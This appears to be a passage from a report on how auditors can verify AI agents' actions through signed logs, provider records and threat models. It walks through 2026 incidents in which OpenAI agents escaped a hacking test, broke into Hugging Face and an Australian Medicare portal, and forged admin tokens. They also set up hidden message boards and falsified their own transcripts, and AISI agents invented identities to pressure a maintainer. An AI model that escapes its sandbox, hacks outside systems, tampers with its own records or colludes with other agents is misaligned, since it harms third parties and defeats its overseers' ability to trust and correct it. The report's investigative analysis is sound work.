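A third party that both companies trust solves the problem. In a protocol that Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann published in 1996, the shop first sends its request in encrypted form, with a signature. The payment company signs a receipt for the encrypted text. The shop then gives the decryption key to the third party, which signs it and makes it available to both companies so that they can complete their evidence. Until then, the payment company cannot read the request, and its receipt covers only unreadable text.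 Other protocols involve the third party only if one side complains that the other has stopped midway.

Suppose an agent issues a refund, and the shop and the payment company must both sign the receipt. Both signatures together are good evidence that the companies accepted the same account of the refund. If one signature is missing, that company may have refused to sign, its system may have crashed, or it may have signed a copy that the other company is now withholding. The company that signs last can also wait to see whether a dispute arises before it signs. An auditor should therefore ask both companies for their copies, and the companies should agree beforehand on what a missing signature means. They might decide, for example, that if there is no fully signed receipt after 24 hours, the shop must look up the refund in the ledger. This may be enough in ordinary commerce, because a payment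 company that kept withholding receipts would lose customers.

### Whether the records survive and who can get them

If *d* days pass between an event and its discovery, and another *r* days before someone asks for the record, the provider has to keep the record for at least *d* + *r* days. For a planned audit, this sum is the age of the oldest record the auditor needs. An auditor who starts on 15 January needs payment records from 1 November, which are 75 days old by then. Retention periods can differ by provider, product and contract, so the shop should check the period for each record before November starts, and export any record that would expire before the audit.

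Some operators have a zero-retention contract, under which the model provider does not keep prompts and replies after responding. A clinic may have good reasons to want this, but it gives up what may be the only copy of its model traffic outside its control. The provider could partly compensate by signing each reply together with a hash of the prompt and leaving the text with the operator. An auditor could then verify any text the operator handed over, but not text it withheld. The auditor can detect some missing calls by comparing the provider's bills with the operator's logs. If the provider charged for 9,000 calls in November and the harness logged 8,940, the auditor can ask about the other 60.

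Surviving records may lack a field that the auditor needs. If the payment company's list gives amounts but no order or transaction numbers, the auditor cannot tell two €40 refunds apart. The shop can often prevent this by putting the order number in the payment reference.

Inaccurate clocks can also make the order of events uncertain. If the authorisation server dates a grant 14:02:10 and the payment company dates the refund 14:02:08, the agent seems to have acted without permission. But if each clock may be wrong by up to three seconds, the grant could have come first. The auditor can be sure of the order only if the two times differ by more than six seconds. A refund request that contains the grant's unpredictable identifier establishes the order without any clock, as the lottery result did for e3.

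An auditor usually has no contract with the shop's providers, so it needs the shop's consent to get their records. If the shop downloads and forwards the list of refunds, it can delete a line first, so the auditor should get the list directly from the payment company or insist on an export signed by that company. The payment company may refuse to hand over logs that also contain other customers' data.

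Finally, providers have their own interests. A payment company that lost refunds would rather not document the loss, and a model provider may hesitate to contradict a large customer.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a log of more than 17,000 attacker events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. But Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether that model was hosted by a provider or had open weights, which anyone can run.

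Service logs are often not enough to answer this question, and here the attackers' methods made it harder. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents had found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet. Requests made with those credentials would have looked like the users' own. The agents also routed traffic through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so some network addresses in the log would probably have pointed there.

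The agents were OpenAI's, so OpenAI held the records from their side. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when they escaped their test environment and looked for solutions to the test on Hugging Face. For a week, neither company could connect its records with the other's.

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of its production systems | Its evaluation runs continue |
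| 16 | It discloses the intrusion, with the model unknown | |
| 17 | | It asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | An alert reveals odd activity in its research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | It confirms that it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI reports | It finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company |
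| 21 | | It announces that its models were involved |

Three matches connected the two investigations. Two of the credentials that OpenAI found were ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI package server, which supplied software to the agents, and the account at the third company where the agents stored their files. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because different attackers can obtain the same leaked credential, and OpenAI treats that match only as a sign of a possible connection. The server address and the storage account are much harder to explain as coincidences. Hugging Face could not have recognised the attackers from its own log, and OpenAI's alert did not show whose systems its agents had entered.

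This account of the matching comes from OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also reports that the company asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, but its source is an OpenAI presentation. The attribution is still very credible, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to breaking into another company's systems. Even so, OpenAI's July announcement (2026) was titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which mentions a partnership but not who caused the incident.

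Other parts of OpenAI's account deserve more caution. It attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. This attribution favours the company. It may well be true, but Hugging Face's log did not show which model was used. OpenAI both operated these agents and provided their models, so no outside model provider held a second copy of the calls. Fortune (2026) reported that an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July.

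Investigators also need both sets of records to establish the agents' purpose. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The log of its actions is consistent with this reading. But the task the agent had been given was in OpenAI's records, and without it an investigator could have interpreted the same cautious steps as attempted theft.

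Records of permissions had failed inside OpenAI as well. Many research runs shared one credential for the package server, so the credential did not identify which run had made a request. In late June, agents exploited a flaw that made the server issue them a genuine administrator token, a digital pass with full rights. Later, agents stole the signing key and forged such tokens themselves. A log of issued tokens would list the genuine token as an ordinary permission and could miss the forged ones. To find the forged tokens, an investigator would have to compare the tokens the server accepted with those it had issued.

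Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its evidence. It first sent attack records to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data left the company. This was fortunate because a seller of commercial models turned out to be responsible for the attack.

### The Medicare statistics portal

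In June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the main dates are:

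- **19 June, around 4 to 5 am:** the agent breaks into the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion after a review that spanned billions of agent runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Services Australia's security team finds the email in its daily check.
- **15 September:** the team confirms that the flaw exists.

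An earlier report, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the intrusion to 18 June rather than 19 June. Both dates are probably right, because 4 am on 19 June in Canberra was 11 am on 18 June in San Francisco. An investigator who searched the portal's log for 18 June, Canberra time, would have searched the wrong day.

Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the intrusion and 29 passed afterwards. If the portal had kept its logs for 60 days, they would still have existed when OpenAI found the intrusion but would have expired before the email arrived. OpenAI explained the 29-day delay as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a reason to delay a full account, but a poor reason to delay a two-line message asking the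 agency to preserve its logs.

The email also shows why evidence of receipt has to specify what the recipient did. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that there had been no notification before 10 September. The email reached the agency's mailbox that day, but nobody on the security team noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI could have proved that it sent the email on 10 September, but only the government's records could show when anyone read it.

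OpenAI's records are also the main source for what the agent did. According to the email, the agent ran commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's later public statement mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names but not the test file, so someone who read only that statement would not learn that the agent had written anything to a government server.

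Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, which established that someone could have entered the portal this way. The server's log for that morning in June, or the test file with its creation time, would be better evidence that the agent had done so, because neither record comes from OpenAI's own systems. But since the agent used no account, the log might show the requests and a network address without showing that an AI agent had sent them or what its task was.

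OpenAI said its review found no evidence that patient records were accessed. ITPro reported that the portal held no private data about individuals, which is better evidence that no patient records were accessed than OpenAI's search of its own records. The agent could still have used the server to reach other systems, so the conclusion also depends on Albanese's statement in September that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network.

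Early assurances about other websites may have been too broad. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' contact with three other sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, appeared "entirely normal". Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the state's premier later said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the bureau. This may have been separate from the earlier contact, since OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that new live monitoring had allowed the company to notify the state government of an improper access within 48 hours.

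At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Such a search can miss agents whose records it did not include or behaviour it was not designed to recognise. The sites' operators could check the result only if their own logs identified Anthropic's agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, the government accepted every recommendation of its review, including mandatory reporting, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Infobae notes that the announcement gave no deadlines. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could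 have shortened the 29 days before the email, but not the 54 days before OpenAI documented the intrusion. To shorten those 54 days, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents live in June, or the portal would have had to detect the intrusion itself.

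## What can outside investigators establish?

Most of what the public knows about the Medicare intrusion comes from OpenAI, as does much of the account of the Hugging Face attack. An outside investigator can check a company's account of its own agents, and the result usually carries the label "independent". That label covers at least five separate arrangements:

- who pays for the work, in money or in kind
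- who chooses the material that the investigator reads
- who controls access to systems, staff and tools
- who may remove information from the findings
- who decides whether and when to publish

An investigation can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Suppose the shop invites a professor to look into complaints about missing refunds. She takes no fee and may publish whatever she finds, but the shop picks the fifty complaints she reads, so it can leave out the embarrassing ones however honest she is. A paid accountant who draws a random sample from the payment company's own list may well produce better evidence.

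Readers should worry most about the arrangement that could have changed the finding they care about. The investigator's fee hardly matters if the finding is a count of messages in a database, but it matters a great deal who extracted the database. The fee matters more if the finding is a judgement that a company responded well to an incident.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers six days at OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

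OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

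The investigators had two main sources. The first was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The second was a message board that the agents had set up, without permission, in the storage of OpenAI's package server. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used this board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's developers estimate that this flaw affects 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside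 their task.

This answers the question about purpose that Hugging Face's log left open. Wijk and colleagues also attribute about 95 per cent of the attacking agents to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives OpenAI's account only limited support, because the investigators presumably learned from OpenAI which model had produced each transcript.

| Part of independence | Terms of the investigation |
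|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Choice of material | OpenAI extracted the data; the investigators could ask for more |
| Access and tools | The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not search OpenAI's systems or query the internal model |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public |
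| Publication | OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms |

The investigators received a better selection of transcripts as the work went on. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, partly overlapping with the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits led them to revise and expand the report significantly, so a report based only on the original two days would have been much thinner.

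They also tested whether the new set was complete, the same way an auditor would check the shop's log. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 per cent of the board's messages, and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90 per cent of the activity, since many have small gaps. If the second figure rests on the same sample, its margin of error is about six percentage points.

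The sample came from the board, so the investigators could not use it to find an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. They found that agents also communicated elsewhere, and they judge from the transcripts that this was a small minority of the traffic. But most of those transcripts were in the set because the agent had used the board. The earlier search for signs of intrusion partly addresses this problem because it did not depend on the board alone.

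Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, apart from places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Other investigators should include a similar statement, because it lets them warn readers that something important is missing even when they aren't allowed to describe it. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest.

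The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Investigators who refuse a fee still face this kind of pressure on their independence if they need the company's permission to return.

### Falsified transcripts and an AI analyst

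Some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found false tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small experiment that was obvious to a reader.

The 7 per cent is a share of transcripts, so the share of false entries must be far lower. It is also a minimum, because the automated search that produced the count missed cases the investigators know of, including the transcript of the agent that started the board.

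Only OpenAI's software was supposed to write these records, but in at least 96 runs the agent under investigation wrote to them too. This affects some findings much more than others. The message count comes from the board and does not depend on the tool calls in the transcripts. The finding that the attack ended on 13 July has outside support, because Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents' access that day. The finding about motive depends on the agents' reasoning text, which they showed no interest in falsifying.

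The weakest findings are those about things that did not happen. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent erase its history after the fact, but they acknowledge that a successful erasure might leave no trace. They argue that if agents had hidden their tampering, the investigation would probably have found some cases between that and the crude tests it did find. This is a sensible argument about probability, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had copied the board earlier. Agents had administrator rights on the machines that hosted the board by 19 July, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The investigators consider it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy, but cannot rule it out. An automated second record outside the agents' reach would have let them compare the two directly.

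The investigators also had too much to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the company under investigation, and other copies of it had taken part in the attack.

The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent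 suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They expect the errors to make the agents look better motivated, or better coordinated, than they were. This should lower a reader's trust in the anecdotes and in any number that depends on a model's classification. For instance, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

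People could not have read everything in six days, but the investigators could have checked the model's work more thoroughly. They could have labelled a random sample by hand and published the model's error rate on it. They could also have repeated the main classifications with a model from another developer. OpenAI might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines. Hugging Face took a similar approach when it analysed the attack.

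### Questions outside the scope

The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and any targets other than Hugging Face. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for repair. METR had earlier published a list of questions it thought such investigations should answer. The scope excluded three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

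People soon disagreed about whether there was a pattern. On 4 September, four researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki as a message board in May and June. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that OpenAI had known about this before the Hugging Face attack and had kept it out of METR and Redwood's investigation. He called for mandatory disclosure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson also said the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts.

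OpenAI is probably right that a different group of agents used the wiki, since the researchers who found it think so too. But that doesn't answer the objection. An investigator asking about a broader pattern would have wanted the wiki more than almost any other evidence, and OpenAI both held that evidence and had a say in whether anyone asked. Wijk and colleagues did report that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Readers in August could therefore suspect a pattern, but they could not know that agents had covered a volunteer website with thousands of posts.

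### Investigations from public traces

The researchers who found the wiki did not need anyone's permission. Two of them, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, told Reuters that they discovered it in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they and two colleagues describe about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to a timed research task and ways around their restrictions. The researchers published the data so that others could check it.

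OpenAI had no influence over what the investigators read or wrote, but as outsiders they could see only what the agents had posted. They call their reconstruction a best guess, and they could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They describe the agents as "self-identifying" as OpenAI's, which is the right wording because anyone can type a company's name into a wiki. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, which is much stronger evidence than the posts.

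Public traces are also a poor guide to how far an incident extends. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers kept finding more sites after the wiki became public. Fortune (2026) quoted one researcher as saying the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the original report. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

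Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, made two larger searches of this kind. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a public service that visits web addresses and publishes the results. Agents had apparently used the service to get around limits on their internet access. The records contain tens of thousands of such requests and three attempted hacks, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In each case the agents seem to have been looking up ordinary data.

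Cable and colleagues link the second and third attempts to the group of agents from the wiki because the targets, methods and timing match, but they don't make that link for the university library. They have more confidence in the activity from 6 March 2026 onwards than in similar requests from November 2025.

A follow-up paper, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), adds data from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests for a US Department of Education site through the archive, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those matched one question in a public test of web research, which is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. The tag is weaker evidence of who ran the agents, since a sender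 can write anything in it.

The two reports are careful about questions that the traces leave open. For each, one can name a record that might settle it.

| Open question | How Cable and colleagues word it | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents that probed Library and Archives Canada? | They "do not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI | OpenAI's run records, or another developer's |
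| Did any of the three attempted hacks succeed? | None appears to have succeeded, but they cannot rule it out | The target sites' server logs |
| Why did agents send odd values to the Department of Education's site? | The purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning | The agents' transcripts |
| Did the agents learn this behaviour in training? | The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it | The developer's training records |

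One of these records did come from a target site. The Department of Education said it had found no impact on its services, which supports describing that attempt as a failure.

Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, which also lists posts by volunteers, follows the same practice. It marks two of the October posts "Model and operator unknown". A third post names models, including GLM 5 and Grok 4.5, that tried to get past restrictions on a US government website during test runs, and its summary says that no successful bypass was established. That wording is better than "the attempts failed", which would need evidence from the website. Naming a model does not identify the operator, because many people can run the same model.

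The traces can omit incidents more serious than those they contain. Cable and colleagues found three hacking attempts, but not the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal on 19 June, although they did find the attempt on another Australian health site a day or two later. Similarly, Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI's own review found that agents had used developer credentials found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. The data was public, but the agents were not supposed to obtain it that way. Outsiders can prove that an incident happened, but they would need the company's complete records to show that they have found every one.

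### When the investigator is also the operator

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of its agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI itself ran the agents, held the records, investigated the incident and published the findings.

It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

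These admissions go against AISI's interest, and they came quickly. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, was already quoting AISI's technical paper on 5 August, eight days after the last run. That delay was much shorter than OpenAI's in the Medicare case. AISI did not have to negotiate for access to its own transcripts.

AISI's reassurances need more support than its admissions. AISI wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no real-world harm resulted. That qualification is honest, but the people the agents targeted are best placed to confirm that there was no harm. The maintainer's refusal is an example of evidence from one of them. An outsider would also need the transcripts of the other 112 runs to check that AISI had overlooked nothing in them. Without the number of runs for each model, the figures do not show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol.

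### Who can compel evidence?

Neither the investigators at OpenAI nor Transluce could demand records; the former depended on an invitation and the latter on whatever websites had kept. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that American law has no general requirement to disclose every such incident. According to the article, even less disclosure is likely in China, where companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public.

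IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, which gives some evidence of what voluntary disclosure produces. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12 per cent. Manifold sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its list probably makes the industry look more open than it is, because it cannot include incidents that nobody has made public.

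California has gone further than federal law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would not obviously qualify. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the act does not require an outside audit.

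New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to report under it. A duty to report also differs from a power to investigate, because it requires the company to give its own account but does not specify who will check that account against the transcripts.

In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board is a standing investigator that can subpoena an airline's records after a crash and does not need the airline's consent to begin. The United States has no equivalent for AI incidents, so each investigation starts with a negotiation over access. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, can demand documents, but its job is to enforce consumer-protection and competition law, and it need not publish an account of what any agent did.

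For now, the main proposal for regular access is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, by early October Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic said that its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. The article also reports that leaders of several AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to external auditors.

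This could give evaluators much better access than METR and Redwood had in six days, and might let them ask about patterns and training. The payment arrangement is worse, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their objection is good because Accenture could lose far more than one contract by publishing an unwelcome finding. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

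## Against whom does the evidence hold?

How much a record proves, like how much an evaluator's independence matters, depends on whom the reader suspects. The shop's engineers can use the signature on their log to tell fairly well whether an intruder has changed it. A customer who suspects the shop learns little from that signature, because the shop holds the key.

A threat model specifies who might falsify or withhold evidence, what they can do, and whom the auditor trusts. The table gives one for a version of the November claim: every refund made with the agent's payment credential in November has an accurate entry in the harness log.

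| Element | The shop's threat model |
|---|---|
| Claim protected | Every refund under the agent's credential has an accurate entry |
| Who might falsify or withhold records | The shop, the agent, or an outsider who breaks in |
| What they can write to | The harness log, but not the payment company's ledger |
| Which keys they hold | The shop holds the log's signing key; the others hold none |
| When they act | Before the harness signs an entry, or at any time afterwards |
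| Who may collude | The shop's employees with one another |
| Whom the auditor trusts | The payment company, to list refunds correctly |
| What the model excludes | Refunds made with an employee's password, and a false list from the payment company |

A description of the adversary should include when it acts, which is easy to omit. A checkpoint lodged in November can expose a shop that rewrites an earlier entry in December, but it can't show that the entry was false when the shop first wrote it.

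*Notarized Agents*, which proposes that services sign receipts for the requests they receive, has an unusually explicit threat model. The adversary can edit the agent's logs, control all the operator's systems and network connections, and submit junk to the public receipt log, but doesn't hold the signing keys of legitimate services. The paper acknowledges that if every service colludes with the operator, the system cannot detect what they fabricate together.

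### Five adversaries and four kinds of record

The next table compares records for the same claim. "Exposes" means that an auditor who checks the record would discover that something is wrong, though perhaps not who did it. The signed log is hash-chained, and one outside witness holds the checkpoint, which already covers the entries in question. The provider record is the payment company's list of refunds, which the auditor gets directly from the company. Although that list is also a second record, the last column refers to a log of the traffic between the harness and the payment company, kept by an unrelated firm.

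| Adversary | Signed log | Signed log with outside checkpoint | Provider record | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who edits the stored log | Exposes in part: edits break the chain, but a cut at the end may not show | Exposes: the log no longer matches the lodged head and entry count | Exposes: the ledger still has the original refund | Exposes: the firm still has the original traffic |
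| An agent that can influence its log | Cannot: the harness signs the false entry | Cannot: the checkpoint covers the false entry | Exposes: the ledger has the refund as the company made it | Exposes in part: the agent may reach the payment company by another route |
| An operator who holds the signing key | Cannot: the operator can rewrite the log and sign it again | Exposes in part: later rewriting shows, but original lies and omissions do not | Exposes: the operator cannot change the ledger | Exposes in part: the operator may send some requests around the firm |
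| An operator colluding with a witness | Cannot: the operator can still re-sign a rewritten log | Cannot: the witness swaps the old checkpoint for a new one | Exposes: the payment company has no part in the scheme | Exposes in part: the operator may send some requests around the firm |
| A provider that misreports | Exposes in part: the two records differ, but either could be wrong | Exposes in part: it also shows that the shop wrote its entry before the dispute | Cannot: this is the false record | Exposes in part: the company's original reply may contradict its later list |

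The provider record is the strongest evidence here because the claim is about events in the provider's own ledger. If the shop instead claimed that a manager had approved every refund, the payment company's list would not help against any of these adversaries, and the auditor would need the identity provider's log of grants.

The ratings also depend on who keeps each record. If the firm that logs the traffic were also the witness, collusion would ruin both records. In the Hearsay study, Dai and colleagues assumed that the ledger's operator was honest, so that arrangement alone would not justify the second record's ratings against a dishonest operator. Zhao's proof about incomplete logs does not cover a provider that misreports, because it assumes that independent writers record accurately. If the shop, the payment company and the outside firm all lied together, none of the four records would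 expose them. The auditor would then have to ask customers for their bank statements.

### Brömme's evidence claim

Brömme's evidence claim has six parts and connects a single piece of evidence to the threat it is supposed to withstand. The table lists these parts first for Brömme's own example, in which a human analyst approves a step by an agent that repairs systems, and then for the manager's approval of the €400 refund.

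| Part | Brömme's approval record ae-0042 | The manager's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The analyst's approval under policy AI-GOV-07, version 1.3 | Approval of the refund on order 1002 |
| Property | Evidence of a recorded approval | The manager's key signed the approval before the refund request went out |
| Mechanism | A signed record, a reference to its place in the sequence, and a hash lodged outside | A signature by the manager's registered key, and a hash of the signed approval in the refund request |
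| Assumptions | The approver's key is valid, recording was active, and the role record and policy are available | Only the manager could use the key, and the payment company kept the hash correctly |
| Limitation | It does not by itself establish actual authorisation, wisdom or legal sufficiency | It does not show that the manager read the request or that the customer got the money |
| Threat scope | Someone later denies or alters the approval record | The manager later denies the approval, or the shop invents one after the refund |

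The hash in the refund request protects against an approval invented later. The shop could not have computed the hash before the signed approval existed, and the payment company holds a copy of it. Without the hash, the shop could ask the manager in December to sign a backdated approval, and the signature would be valid.

Brömme sorts threats into those from inside the organisation, those from outside it, and those aimed at the evidence system. In one outside threat, a customer could hide instructions in a complaint and get the agent to refund €400. The log, the ledger and the outside traffic record would all accurately show the refund, even though the shop never wanted it. Brömme therefore wants operators to record which outside content the agent read before it acted.

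Someone can attack the evidence system simply by lodging checkpoints only for harmless records. Brömme also warns that an AI agent used as an auditor can be compromised like any other agent, and that its findings need evidence of their own. Separate keys and human checks on a sample help, but Brömme leaves open whether evidence about the auditor solves the problem or only raises the same problem about that evidence.

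The notation does not yet include a rule for combining claims. Suppose one claim about the €400 refund holds only if the manager is honest, and another holds only if the payment company is honest. The combined claim that "the refund was approved and paid" depends on both assumptions, so it holds only against threats that both original claims cover. Operators can easily lose track of this when they put several well-supported claims in one sentence.

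Naming the property is useful because people otherwise treat the existence of a log as the evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this shortcut on 64 constructed cases with known gaps in their records. Accepting any trace as sufficient led to overclaiming in 75 per cent of cases, and accepting any ledger did so in 50 per cent. Checking each property separately produced no overclaims, but its mean accuracy was only 56.25 per cent. These percentages depend on which gaps Solozobov built into the cases, so they don't show how often real auditors make the mistake.

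Like Brömme, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls for written limitations. It describes evidence records for changes in public registries, and each record lists both the claims it supports and those it does not.

### Wang's test of compliance determinability

The same records can lead to different verdicts under different threat models. In *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?*, Wang (2026) calls a fact about compliance determinable if every history that fits the available evidence gives the same answer. ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, is a machine-readable language for permissions, prohibitions and duties. Wang wrote the position paper for a workshop on ODRL's future on 20 and 21 July 2026, although W3C's *Workshop Agenda* (2026) lists no talk on it.

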